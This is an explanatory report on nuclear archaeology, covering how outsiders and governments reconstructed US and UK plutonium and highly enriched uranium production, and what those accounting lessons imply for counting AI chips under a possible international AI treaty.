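# Reconstructing past plutonium and enriched uranium production, and what it offers for counting AI chips

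## What is nuclear archaeology, and why compare it with counting AI chips?

Nuclear archaeology is the reconstruction of how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium a country has produced. These are the two main fissile materials, which can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. Researchers work from operating records, from measurements at old reactors, enrichment plants and waste stores, and from any other surviving evidence. They usually want to check a declaration, a government's own statement of what it holds or once made.

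Nuclear archaeology deals with production that outside inspectors did not observe. Inspectors who are present while a plant runs can measure what goes in and what comes out, a practice known as safeguards. But most of the world's weapon material came from plants with no foreign inspectors. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) argues that if a country concealed its past operations, checking its account will probably require reconstructing its production history in detail.

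People who study how governments might limit artificial intelligence face a similar problem. Companies train and run AI models on specialised processors called AI chips, or accelerators, and factories were making them in large numbers long before anyone proposed a treaty that would require counting them.

### Plutonium, enriched uranium and why they are the hard part

Plutonium forms in a nuclear reactor when an atom of uranium-238, the common kind of uranium, absorbs a neutron and then decays over a few days into plutonium-239. *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter 1993), the paper that founded the field, explains where the neutrons go. Each atom of uranium-235 that splits releases about 2.4 neutrons. When the reactor runs steadily, one of these splits another atom, about one makes plutonium, and about 0.4 are lost. The reactor therefore makes roughly one gram of plutonium for every megawatt-day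 of heat, so anyone who knows its power and running time can make a first estimate of its plutonium production. For example, a 25-megawatt reactor, about the size of North Korea's at Yongbyon, would make about 7.5 kilograms in 300 days at full power.

The plutonium is still inside intensely radioactive fuel. To extract it, operators work remotely from behind heavy shielding to chop up the fuel, dissolve it in hot nitric acid and separate out the plutonium with a solvent. This step is called reprocessing.

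Highly enriched uranium (HEU) comes from a different kind of plant. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. HEU contains at least 20 percent, and weapons generally use 90 percent or more. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical, so the plant separates them using their weight difference of about one percent. In a modern plant, centrifuges spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. One machine achieves little, so operators connect many stages in series. The plant produces enriched uranium and depleted leftovers, called tails. By Fetter's figures, making 5.5 kilograms of weapon-grade HEU leaves about a tonne of tails. Making 220 kilograms of low-enriched fuel for power stations would leave the same amount, so knowing that an enrichment plant exists and how much its tails weigh isn't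 enough to determine what it made.

Designing a bomb around this material is the easier task. The Hiroshima weapon fired one piece of HEU into another, and weapon builders have stockpiled devices of that type without testing one. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* describes the difficulty of producing the materials as the main technical barrier to acquiring nuclear weapons. Fetter adds that they are also the most expensive part. A bomb needs only a small amount. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants around the world, assumes that a first-generation implosion bomb takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, or HEU containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, including production losses. The United States has declassified the fact that 4 kilograms of plutonium can be enough.

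The material also lasts. Plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to decay by half, and uranium-235 takes far longer, so kilograms produced in the 1950s still matter today. A government could dismantle every warhead it owned, keep the metal and build new ones, so arms-control specialists want to count all the material a country has ever made as well as its warheads. They are far from being able to do this. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) cites an uncertainty of plus or minus 120 tonnes in the world's past production of HEU, equivalent to about 5,000 nuclear weapons.

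### The material balance, and what it can miss

People who keep accounts of nuclear material rely on one equation:

acquisitions − removals − measured stock = inventory difference

Acquisitions are all the material a country produced or bought, and removals are all the material that left its stock, for instance in weapon tests, as reactor fuel or in waste. Subtracting removals from acquisitions gives the stock that should exist, and the inventory difference is that figure minus the measured stock. For a single accounting period, the US Department of Energy (DOE) writes the inventory difference as MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE, where PB is the stock at the start, X the increases, Y the decreases and PE the stock at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for", the IAEA's name for the inventory difference.

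For separate items, such as sealed fuel rods, the difference should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. For bulk material, such as powder or liquid, operators expect a difference even when nobody has stolen anything, because every measurement carries some error and processing is untidy.

A country's nuclear material accounts can balance even when they leave some material out. Suppose a country declares 100 kilograms of plutonium, in twenty cans of five kilograms each. Inspectors weigh the cans and find five kilograms in every one. The declaration is correct, because each item on the list is what the government said it was. Now suppose the country also ran a second reactor for a year and stored the eight kilograms it made in an undeclared cellar. The declaration is still correct, but it is not complete. The books balance, with 100 kilograms acquired and 100 in store,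 because officials left out both the second reactor and the plutonium it made.

Weighing the twenty cans more carefully will not reveal the other eight kilograms. An inspector needs some separate reason to believe that the country made 108 kilograms. If 108 is the first term in the equation, the inventory difference becomes eight kilograms, so the inspector knows roughly how much to look for. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) makes a similar distinction by treating the detection of diverted declared material and the detection of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country as separate objectives.

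### How the field began

For most of the cold war the nuclear powers kept their stocks secret. Outside the intelligence agencies, the only figures came from independent analysts, who worked out production from what they could learn about the plants. The United States and the United Kingdom began to publish their own accounts in the 1990s.

Fetter's paper dates from the same period. Washington and Moscow had agreed to cut their combined arsenals from some 50,000 warheads to fewer than 10,000, and several smaller programmes were ending or under challenge. North Korea said that it had run its reactor only at low power, had never refuelled it and had separated no plutonium from its spent fuel, but Western intelligence analysts were suspicious. South Africa's figure for the HEU it had made while it had nuclear ambitions was also in doubt. Other governments wanted grounds for believing each country's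 account of its nuclear past.

Fetter would have inspectors start with the plant's records. They could ask for a reactor's fuel loadings, power levels and coolant temperatures, and compare these with records of uranium purchases and electricity use. A consistent false history is hard to invent, but Fetter thought that people who knew the plant well could do it. They could claim that a reactor had reached its present state on its first load of fuel, when in fact the operators had removed an earlier load and extracted the plutonium. They could also record a batch of HEU as a larger batch of power-station fuel that would have needed the same amount of natural uranium and enrichment effort. Laboratories can test the age of paper and ink, but someone can alter a computer file without leaving a trace.

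Fetter therefore proposed using two kinds of physical evidence: long-lived radioactive isotopes that neutrons create in the permanent parts of a reactor, and the isotopic make-up of an enrichment plant's tails. Fetter expected most declarations to be honest and offered the measurements for cases where the records fail to settle a doubt. The International Panel on Fissile Materials later added that the longer governments wait to declare and investigate, the less physical evidence will be left to examine.

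### How an AI chip is made

AI chips are also made through a chain of specialised plants. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides the work into design, fabrication and packaging. Engineers at a company such as NVIDIA spend a year or more designing the circuit, then send the finished files to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers.

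A wafer is a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. The fab coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etches the resulting pattern into the material underneath. It then adds another layer and repeats the process, taking hundreds of steps in all. Machines process the whole wafer at once, so all the chips on it are made together.

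The wafers then usually go to a different plant, which cuts them into rectangles called dies, each a single chip. Contamination or a small equipment fault can ruin a die's circuits, and the share of dies that work is called the yield. The working dies go on to packaging. AI chips use advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, made by piling memory chips on top of one another. In NVIDIA's H100, six memory stacks surround one processor. After final tests, manufacturers mount the package on a circuit board, build the boards into servers, and ship the servers to data centres.

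Each of these steps affects the count. In an invented example, a fab finishes 1,000 wafers with room for 60 dies on each. At a yield of 70 percent, it has 42,000 working dies. If each AI chip contains two, that is enough for at most 21,000 chips, and fewer can be finished if memory or packaging runs short. An outsider who knew only the number of wafers could not work this out, just as someone who knew a reactor's power but not its running time could say little about how much plutonium it made.

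### Why a limit on AI would need a count

Suppose governments agreed to forbid training AI models above a certain size. Inspectors could visit the data centres that each country declared and check what the machines there were doing, but they would learn nothing about chips elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that governments can rule out covert, dangerous development if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are doing something else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly give verifiers two tasks. They must check the declared uses of large-scale computing, and they must establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. The second task is the same completeness problem that inspectors face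 with plutonium.

Scher and Thiergart think looking for data centres is less reliable than counting chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which are likely to hold AI chips, and from a distance AI chips are hard to tell from other computers. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, so a violator may not need a conspicuous building.

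New chips are easier to count because, according to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 fabs make the most advanced ones, and inspectors could track the chips from there. Older chips have no such starting point. Millions already existed when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and the two knew of no central tracking, only public estimates that were often very uncertain.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would depend heavily on accounting for these older chips. Each party would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to locate and inventory every cluster of chips that the treaty covers, and to move them into declared facilities. A register would list the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available. Broken chips would count as working until their certified destruction. A party could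 record every serial number correctly and still leave out a warehouse full of chips, so the other parties would need their own estimate of how many chips it should have.

Their estimate would need to be fairly accurate. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are concerned with uses of thousands of chips over several months. If a country had five million chips, an error of one percent would be 50,000 chips, twice the number that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. An estimate with that margin could reveal a very large hidden stock, but could not rule out a smaller one that was still dangerous.

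Scher and Thiergart suggest that secure mechanisms built into AI chips might one day let governments control their use without counting or locating them. But they judge that today's chips are probably too insecure for this to work against a determined state, and governments would have to find old chips before fitting extra devices to them.

The fullest early comparison with nuclear verification is *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), most of which Baker wrote while a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team. Baker reviewed half a century of nuclear inspections and concluded that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI development would mostly be ones that arms control had already managed. Uranium and AI chips both have ordinary civilian uses, and both sit in facilities whose owners have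 secrets to protect. In both cases, verified accounts can help to show that nobody is breaking the rules. Baker also lists differences. For example, enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can collect as evidence, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

Baker also sketches how chip accounts might work. Governments would report the location and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip, and inspectors would monitor the fabs and ask to see random samples of the listed chips. Baker reasons that a chip at an undeclared site must either have come from secret production or have left a declared site, so inspectors can watch for both. This reasoning holds for chips made after reporting begins, but a chip sold years earlier may never have been at a declared site. Baker would also have inspectors search for undeclared data centres, but with these older chips they would be in much the same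 position as the IAEA in a country that made plutonium for years before admitting inspectors.

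## How close did outside estimates come to the United States' own figures?

The United States offers the best test of how well outsiders can estimate a country's fissile material. Analysts published estimates of its stocks in the 1980s, when the totals were still secret. The government later released its own accounts, year by year and plant by plant, for plutonium in 1996 and for HEU in 2006. The early estimates were off by 7 to 24 percent, depending on which official figure is used for comparison. Estimates of plutonium from the mid-1990s came within two percent, but by then analysts were using official production figures.

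### From reactor heat to plutonium

Fetter's rule of thumb is one gram of plutonium for every megawatt-day of heat. In *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* (Scientific American, 1985), the American analysts Frank von Hippel, David Albright and Barbara Levi assumed 0.9 kilograms of plutonium for each kilogram of uranium-235 split. Splitting a kilogram releases about 1,000 megawatt-days of heat, so they assumed about 0.9 grams per megawatt-day. This is lower than Fetter's figure partly because some of the new plutonium splits before operators remove the fuel.

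A hypothetical reactor that runs at 2,000 megawatts for 300 days a year produces 600,000 megawatt-days of heat. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, it makes 540 kilograms of plutonium a year. This is close to what real reactors achieved. *Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium 1996* (Albright, Berkhout and Walker, 1997) lists the official figures by year and site. They show that the Hanford site in Washington State produced 4,187 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium in 1963. Eight reactors made nearly all of it, about 520 kilograms each.

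The conversion factor depends on how operators run the reactor. Fuel that stays in longer accumulates more plutonium-240, which bomb designers prefer to avoid. Weapon-grade plutonium contains less than 7 percent plutonium-240, and fuel-grade plutonium contains between 7 and 19 percent. *Consistency Tests for the Declarations of U.S. Fissile-Material Production* (von Hippel, 2011) used a factor of 0.7 grams per megawatt-day for fuel-grade production.

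A larger complication is that a reactor's spare neutrons can make materials other than plutonium. The five reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina also made tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the explosive yield of warheads. Each gram of tritium uses neutrons that could have made 72 grams of plutonium. Von Hippel divided the site's declared plutonium production up to 1984, about 34 tonnes, by its heat output and got only 0.57 grams per megawatt-day. An analyst who knew only the heat output and assumed 0.9 grams per megawatt-day would have estimated about 53 tonnes.

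### From electricity and uranium to HEU

Nearly all American HEU came from gaseous diffusion plants, which pump uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 pass through slightly more easily than the heavier ones. Engineers measure the work of separating them in separative work units (SWU), and a diffusion plant's electricity use is roughly proportional to that work.

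The plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, for example, could do 8.3 million SWU a year using 2.1 gigawatts of electrical power, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010*. That is about 18.4 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or about 2,200 kilowatt-hours per SWU. An outsider who knew this ratio and the plant's electricity supply could therefore calculate its capacity. If operators leave 0.2 percent uranium-235 in the tails, weapon-grade HEU takes about 250 SWU per kilogram of uranium-235 it contains. At full capacity, the plant could then produce about 36 tonnes of HEU a year, enriched to 93 percent and containing about 33 tonnes of uranium-235.

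This answer depends heavily on how much uranium-235 is left in the tails. Leaving 0.3 percent reduces the work to about 215 SWU per kilogram, while leaving 0.1 percent raises it to about 325. (Von Hippel's article swaps these two cases, evidently by mistake, since extracting more uranium-235 from the same uranium takes more work.) The same electricity use is therefore consistent with 26 to 39 tonnes of uranium-235.

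An analyst also cannot treat one plant on its own. At its peak in 1960–62, Portsmouth produced 39 to 40 tonnes of uranium-235 a year in HEU, a fifth more than the 33 tonnes calculated above. One reason is that a third diffusion plant, at Paducah in Kentucky, supplied slightly enriched uranium to both Portsmouth and the older plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Some of the electricity used to make Portsmouth's HEU was therefore consumed at Paducah.

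Uranium purchases provide a second check. The government bought about 250,000 tonnes of natural uranium, containing some 1,800 tonnes of uranium-235. If the tails contained 0.2 percent uranium-235, about 500 tonnes of it would have stayed there, so the HEU could have contained at most about 1,300 tonnes. The declared figure turned out to be about 750 tonnes. Purchases can rule out extremely high estimates, but they set only a loose limit because the same uranium also fuelled the plutonium reactors and much of it remained unused.

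By 1985 the government had published the separative work its plants had done each year and the percentage of uranium-235 in the tails, so von Hippel, Albright and Levi didn't have to work from electricity bills. From these figures they calculated that the country could have made up to about 750 tonnes of HEU for weapons before President Lyndon Johnson ended such production in 1964. After allowing for other uses, they concluded that at least 500 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium remained in the weapon stockpile. For plutonium, they used newly released figures on reactor heat and estimated about 100 tonnes.

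A year later, von Hippel, Albright and Levi gave the full analysis in *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals* (1986). They judged that public information allowed "reasonably accurate estimates" of the American stocks. Thomas Cochran, William Arkin and Milton Hoenig, who worked with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had independently reached similar results. With Robert Norris, they published theirs in 1987 in a volume of the *Nuclear Weapons Databook*. The agreement between the two teams is weaker evidence than it seems, because both relied on the same government data and much the same physics, and an error in either would have affected both estimates.

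### What the government published

The US Department of Energy began disclosing figures in December 1993, when it started its Openness Initiative. It released more in June 1994 and published a full plutonium account, *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*, in February 1996.

The production reactors had made 103.4 tonnes of plutonium, of which 90.5 tonnes were weapon-grade and 12.9 tonnes fuel-grade. Other sources, chiefly imports from Britain, brought the total acquired to 111.4 tonnes. Weapon tests, waste and other removals took away 12.0 tonnes, including 2.8 tonnes that the department could not account for. At the end of 1994 the department held 99.5 tonnes, of which 85.0 tonnes were weapon-grade. Albright and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in these holdings at two percent.

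The production figures are mostly measurements that the separation plants made as they recovered the plutonium. But some of the numbers released in December 1993 came from models of reactor physics, essentially the method outsiders used, and the department revised its Hanford figure six months later. The final account may still be too low. The International Panel on Fissile Materials points out that later surveys found much more plutonium in waste, and the original production figures may have missed some of it.

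The Department of Energy took longer to release its HEU figures. It completed a draft report in January 2001 and released it in 2006, after years of freedom-of-information requests and appeals. *Highly Enriched Uranium* puts production from 1945 to 1996 at 1,045.4 tonnes, containing 859.2 tonnes of uranium-235. This gross figure counts some uranium twice, because operators sometimes fed HEU back into the plants to enrich it further. Von Hippel subtracts the material fed back and gets a net figure of about 850 tonnes of HEU, containing about 750 tonnes of uranium-235.

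The government's own first gross figure, the 994 tonnes that the department announced in June 1994, was 51 tonnes below the later total. Officials had relied on existing summary reports and had no time to check them against plant records. They had left out the HEU that electromagnetic separators at Oak Ridge made from 1945 through 1947, the diffusion plant's early HEU below 90 percent enrichment, and whatever Portsmouth made after July 1991. These three omissions total less than 12 tonnes in the report's annual tables, so most of the shortfall must have come from incomplete reports and changes in definitions. The department said it had missed the error because nobody had yet drawn up a material balance.

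### Comparing like with like

Two of the 1985 estimates by von Hippel, Albright and Levi match official figures almost exactly, but only by coincidence. They estimated about 100 tonnes of plutonium, and the government held 99.5 tonnes. They also estimated 750 tonnes of HEU, which is the same number as the net official figure for uranium-235.

The official 99.5 tonnes include 14.4 tonnes of fuel-grade and reactor-grade plutonium. The 1985 estimate was for the weapon stockpile, with a separate figure of 17 tonnes for the other grades, so it should be compared with weapon-grade material alone. The United States had produced 86.2 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium by the end of 1984, which makes the estimate 16 percent too high. But the estimate was of a stock, and some of the 86.2 tonnes had already gone into tests and waste. Subtracting the 4.3 tonnes made after 1984 from the 85.0 tonnes held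 in 1994 gives a stock of roughly 81 tonnes, which makes the estimate 24 percent too high. This second comparison is rough because it ignores later losses and plutonium that the department upgraded to weapon-grade by blending.

The excess is between 14 and 19 tonnes, enough for about 1,700 to 2,400 bombs at the IAEA's 8 kilograms each. Too small an allowance for tritium may explain it. Applying 0.9 grams to all of Savannah River's heat through 1984, and adding Hanford's actual weapon-grade output, gives about 106 tonnes before any losses. This error could therefore have produced an answer near 100 tonnes, though other errors could have done the same.

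The estimate of 750 tonnes of HEU covered only weapons material made before the 1964 cutoff, so it should be compared with production through that year. The official annual tables add up to 806 tonnes through 1964, so the estimate was 7 percent too low by weight. But about a quarter of the official total was less than 70 percent enriched, so it contained only 637 tonnes of uranium-235. If the estimated 750 tonnes were all 93 percent enriched, they would have contained about 700 tonnes, which is 10 percent too high. The true excess is larger, because the 637 tonnes include some material that went through the plants twice.

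Uranium-235 is the fairer measure, because the separative work depends mainly on how much uranium-235 the HEU contains and only weakly on its enrichment. Still, the authors had written "up to about 750", which was correct as an upper limit on weapon-grade HEU.

| Estimate | Quantity | Outside figure (tonnes) | Official figure (tonnes) | Error | Already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American, 1985 | Weapon-grade plutonium, against production through 1984 | about 100 | 86.2 | +16% | Reactor heat |
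| Same | Weapon-grade plutonium, against approximate stock in 1984 | about 100 | about 81 | +24% | Reactor heat |
| Same | HEU made by 1964, by weight | up to 750 | 806 (gross) | −7% | Separative work, tails, uranium purchases |
| Same | HEU made by 1964, by uranium-235 | up to about 700, if 93% enriched | at most 637 | at least +10% | Same |
| Cochran and Hoenig, by 1985 | Plutonium in the weapon stockpile | similar to the first row | 86.2 produced | roughly as first row | Reactor heat |
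| Cochran, Arkin, Norris and Hoenig, 1987 | HEU in or assigned to weapons | about 500 | no matching figure | not calculable | Separative work, tails |
| NRDC, 1995 | All plutonium held | 98.3 | 99.5 | −1.2% | Official production, test use and inventory difference |
| Same | Weapon-grade plutonium held | 83.5 | 85.0 | −1.8% | Same |
| Cochran, 1996 | Plutonium from production reactors | 103.4 | 103.4 | none | The full official account |
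| Albright and colleagues, 1997 | All plutonium held | 99.5 | 99.5 | none | The full official account |

The last two rows show no error because their numbers came from the government. Albright and colleagues used the 1996 account to work out how each grade of plutonium had entered and left the stock, which the department had not explained. Cochran's *U.S. Inventories of Nuclear Weapons and Weapon-Usable Fissile Material* (1996) did much the same. Both are useful as bookkeeping, but neither tests whether outsiders can estimate production.

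NRDC's *U.S. Inventories of Nuclear Weapons and Weapon-Usable Fissile Material* (1995), the earlier version of Cochran's report, falls in between, because the department had already released production by site and NRDC had to estimate only some of the additions and removals. It put plutonium from sources other than the production reactors at 5.8 tonnes, more than a quarter below the official figure of 8.0 tonnes published five months later. Much of the gap was British plutonium, whose quantity was still classified. The error in the total was small mainly because NRDC already knew the other 103 tonnes.

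NRDC's HEU accounting shows how easily an outside account can appear to balance. It assigned about 730 tonnes to weapons and found about 50 tonnes in storage. Subtracting these from the official 994 tonnes left roughly 220 tonnes for naval, civil and other reactors, which NRDC considered reasonable. But 994 tonnes was a low figure for gross production, which includes HEU later fed back into the enrichment plants. Excluding that material, only about 850 tonnes had ever existed, so NRDC had found plausible uses for over 140 tonnes that the country never had. Cochran warned in 1996 that some of the HEU estimates were considerably less certain than those for plutonium.

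### How much "broadly consistent" covers

The International Panel on Fissile Materials concluded in 2010 that the data independent analysts had gathered in the 1980s on uranium purchases, enrichment and reactor power were "broadly consistent" with the government's later declarations. All of those data had also come from the government, so the panel was comparing two sets of official American figures released decades apart, not assessing the analysts' own estimates of the stocks.

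Von Hippel, who co-chaired the panel and had helped to make the 1985 estimates, published the detailed comparison in 2011. Its strongest result is for Hanford. Dividing the declared weapon-grade plutonium by the published heat output through 1963 gives about 0.9 grams per megawatt-day. An independent reactor calculation by Alexander Glaser had predicted 0.87. The difference is about 3 percent, which on the 34 tonnes Hanford had made through 1963 is about a tonne, enough for more than 100 bombs.

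The comparison for Savannah River is less reassuring. Von Hippel attributes its low ratio to tritium production. To test this, he calculates that the missing plutonium would correspond to about 7.5 kilograms of tritium a year between 1970 and 1984, enough to maintain about 6 grams for each of the 23,000 warheads then in the stockpile. That is plausible, since modern warheads use a few grams each, but he had no official tritium figure to compare it with. Someone could conceal a tonne of plutonium from this check just by claiming another 14 kilograms of tritium.

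Von Hippel compared the separative work needed to produce the declared HEU with the work the plants had reported. The two match reasonably well until about 1964. After that, the plants began making large quantities of low-enriched fuel for power stations, which also requires separative work, so the comparison can no longer isolate HEU. Nearly a quarter of gross HEU production came after 1964. Von Hippel's simplified treatment of recycled material also implies an impossible enrichment of more than 100 percent in several later years.

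The uranium balance covers the whole period. The government bought 1,800 tonnes of uranium-235. Von Hippel estimates that about 305 tonnes of it remained in unused or lightly used uranium, which leaves 1,495 tonnes to explain. The declared HEU accounts for 750 tonnes, fuel consumed in plutonium production for 100, and tails for 619, a total of 1,469. The 26-tonne gap is less than 2 percent, and von Hippel considers the agreement better than one should expect from such uncertain inputs.

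Even so, a gap of 26 tonnes would leave room for hidden HEU containing about 15 tonnes of uranium-235; the rest would be in the tails left from making it. By the IAEA's measure of 25 kilograms per bomb, that is enough for 600 bombs. The real margin is wider, because von Hippel calculated the contents of the tails instead of measuring them. The balance gives good reason to believe that the American accounts are roughly right, but it would expose a false declaration only if the omission were much larger than a few tonnes.

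### Why the United States was an easy case

The United States was unusually open about its plutonium production in the 1980s. *The U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* (Arkin, Cochran and Hoenig, 1982) draws on open sources, including an energy official's testimony to a congressional subcommittee on spending. It lists the Department of Energy's plans for raising plutonium output almost reactor by reactor. The department planned to restart a reactor at Savannah River in October 1983 and to blend plutonium containing 12 percent plutonium-240 with a purer grade containing 3 percent.

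Congress had to approve money for all this, so officials had to explain it in public. The enrichment plants also sold fuel services to power companies, and the plants' annual reports included the separative work figures that made an HEU estimate possible. In 1985 an energy official gave the size of the unused uranium stock in testimony, and von Hippel later needed that figure for the uranium balance. Cochran and his coauthors obtained the *Databook*'s reactor heat figures through 1984 from the department.

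However, budget documents can mislead because they describe plans that may not be carried out. Arkin and colleagues expected the planned programmes to raise output from about 1.4 tonnes of plutonium a year to some 4 tonnes by the mid-1980s, counting tritium as the amount of plutonium it displaced. The official figures, which exclude tritium and blended material, stayed below 1.9 tonnes in every year of the 1980s. Congress had cut back the warhead programme, and the Hanford reactor meant to supply part of the increase closed in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident raised concerns about its safety.

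Von Hippel, Albright and Levi covered both superpowers in the same 1986 report, but there was no comparable record of purchases, enrichment or reactor heat for the Soviet Union. They could give only a rough upper limit for Soviet plutonium and could not estimate Soviet HEU.

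## What did the United Kingdom find when it audited its own production?

When officials at the British Ministry of Defence audited the country's fissile material, they found 0.29 tonnes more plutonium and 0.22 tonnes more HEU in store than the records could explain. The audits did not establish how much of either material British plants had made, because the plutonium account started only when the metal reached the weapons factory and the HEU account combined British production with American supplies.

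### The stock figures of 1998

In June 1995 a defence minister told the House of Lords that the government did not comment on its military stocks, according to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament. Three years later the government's *Strategic Defence Review* (1998) listed 7.6 tonnes of plutonium, 21.9 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and 15,000 tonnes of other uranium. The Arms Control Association, an American policy group, described Britain as the first nuclear-weapon state to disclose its total defence stocks. The United States had already published its plutonium account, but did not publish its full HEU account until 2006.

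A minister confirmed in Hansard that the totals included the material inside warheads and submarine reactors. In another answer, in Hansard (1998), he said that the two Windscale Piles, Calder Hall and Chapelcross had made most of the plutonium. But he refused to give its isotopic composition, so readers could not tell how much of it was weapon-grade.

Only 3.5 of the 7.6 tonnes of plutonium were weapons material. The other 4.1 tonnes or so were lower-grade plutonium stored at Sellafield, the reprocessing site in north-west England, and had never gone to the weapons factory. The government put this lower-grade plutonium under international safeguards in the summer of 1998. Counting all 7.6 tonnes as weapons material would have more than doubled the true figure.

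The ministry later explained that it had kept this reactor-grade plutonium away from inspectors, despite having no use for it in weapons, because Calder Hall and Chapelcross had made both reactor-grade and weapon-grade plutonium. An outsider who knew how much plutonium the reactors could produce, and how much reactor-grade plutonium they had made, could have estimated the weapon-grade output.

### The plutonium account of 2000

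The ministry published *Plutonium and Aldermaston* in April 2000. Aldermaston is the site that makes all the fissile parts of British warheads, and the auditors counted the plutonium that had entered and left it since 1952. They did not trace the plutonium back through the reprocessing plant to the reactors, because nobody had been required to keep consolidated records of that path and the surviving reprocessing records lacked the necessary detail. Sellafield also reprocessed civil and military fuel in the same plant. Each year, its accountants divided the plutonium among customers according to how much fuel the plant had processed for each.

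The auditors worked mainly from Sellafield's annual accounts and delivery records, and checked them against Aldermaston's receipts where those survived. Sellafield's early transfer documents had been destroyed, but the annual accounts still listed what had left the site. Where Aldermaston's own accounts were missing, the auditors reconstructed them from movement orders and other papers. They were highly confident in the figures for the 1980s and 1990s, and less confident in those from before the mid-1960s.

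By this reckoning Aldermaston had acquired 16.83 tonnes by the end of March 1999. British sites, chiefly Sellafield, supplied 15.99 tonnes and the United States 0.47. The other 0.37 tonnes came from senders that the early records do not identify. On the other side of the ledger, 13.61 tonnes had left:

- 5.84 tonnes went to the United States.
- 3.93 tonnes went back to Sellafield as manufacturing residues, so that the plant could recover the plutonium.
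- 3.57 tonnes went to three British research sites, mostly as fuel for a civil research reactor at Winfrith.
- 0.20 tonnes went into weapon tests and 0.07 into waste.

That should have left 3.22 tonnes, but the audited stock was 3.51 tonnes. The ministry subtracts the book figure from the measured one, so it reports an inventory difference of plus 0.29 tonnes. The DOE subtracts in the opposite order and would report minus 0.29 tonnes.

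The ministry called this a reasonable result, at 1.7 percent of acquisitions. But that percentage makes the surplus look smaller, because acquisitions count plutonium again each time it returns to Aldermaston after recovery at Sellafield. The surplus is 9 percent of the 3.22 tonnes expected from the records, and would be enough for 36 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each.

The ministry blamed the discrepancy on poor records from the 1950s and early 1960s. Sellafield delivered only about 2.7 tonnes of plutonium up to March 1965, so if the whole discrepancy arose in those years, it equals more than a tenth of the deliveries. British accountants had no regular way to catch such errors at the time. As a minister explained in Hansard (1981), the country introduced the concept of material unaccounted for only in April 1970. By then Aldermaston had received nearly two-thirds of all the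 plutonium Sellafield would send it.

A surplus suggests that the records omit some arrivals or overstate some departures. Material could still be missing, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If, for example, the 0.37 tonnes from unidentified senders duplicated deliveries already listed under Sellafield, the records would account for only 2.85 tonnes, and the unexplained surplus would rise to 0.66 tonnes.

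A summary issued with the account, the Ministry of Defence's *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, described the audit as strong corroboration of the 1998 stock figure. That seems generous, since the ministry had established the 3.51 tonnes by modern accounting and the historical records differed from it by 0.29 tonnes. The summary is more persuasive on the limits of the audit, where it gives the view that no state with a weapons programme would ever account for all its past production with absolute accuracy.

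The source of even a small, known batch of plutonium can be untraceable. In 2001 an MP asked where the 0.3 tonnes of surplus weapon-grade plutonium had come from. The minister replied that it was impossible to identify the specific source (Hansard, 2001).

### The HEU account of 2006

The Ministry of Defence's *Historical Accounting for UK Defence Highly Enriched Uranium* (2006) ran to six pages. The auditors again used annual accounts and the sites' delivery and receipt records, which were in worse condition than the plutonium records. The International Panel on Fissile Materials quotes their list of problems:

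- A considerable number of early records had been destroyed.
- Some surviving records gave no units, so the auditors had to work out what the numbers meant.
- Some quantities had no decimal places and may have been rounded.
- Some records gave no enrichment. The auditors used average figures, or relied on their knowledge of the process to decide whether the material was HEU at all.
- Some records did not distinguish newly made HEU from recycled HEU.
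- Some early records did not mention waste or liquid discharges.

If a clerk entered recycled HEU as new, the recorded acquisitions would be too high, and so would the stock calculated from them. Unrecorded waste would have the same effect, because the books would still include material that had gone. Both errors would make HEU appear to be missing. The auditors found a surplus, so other errors, such as lost receipts, must have outweighed them.

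| Tonnes | Plutonium at Aldermaston, to March 1999 | Defence HEU, to March 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired | 16.83 | 26.36 |
| Removed or used | 13.61 | 4.72 |
| Stock the books predict | 3.22 | 21.64 |
| Audited stock | 3.51 | 21.86 |
| Surplus | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Surplus as share of acquisitions | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Surplus as share of predicted stock | 9.0% | 1.0% |

The HEU balance looks better, but outsiders can do less with it because the ministry did not publish the average enrichment or the uranium-235 content. It also did not say how much HEU Britain had made, how much the United States had supplied, or how much was in weapons, in fresh submarine fuel and in spent fuel. It said that these details could reveal warhead design and submarine performance.

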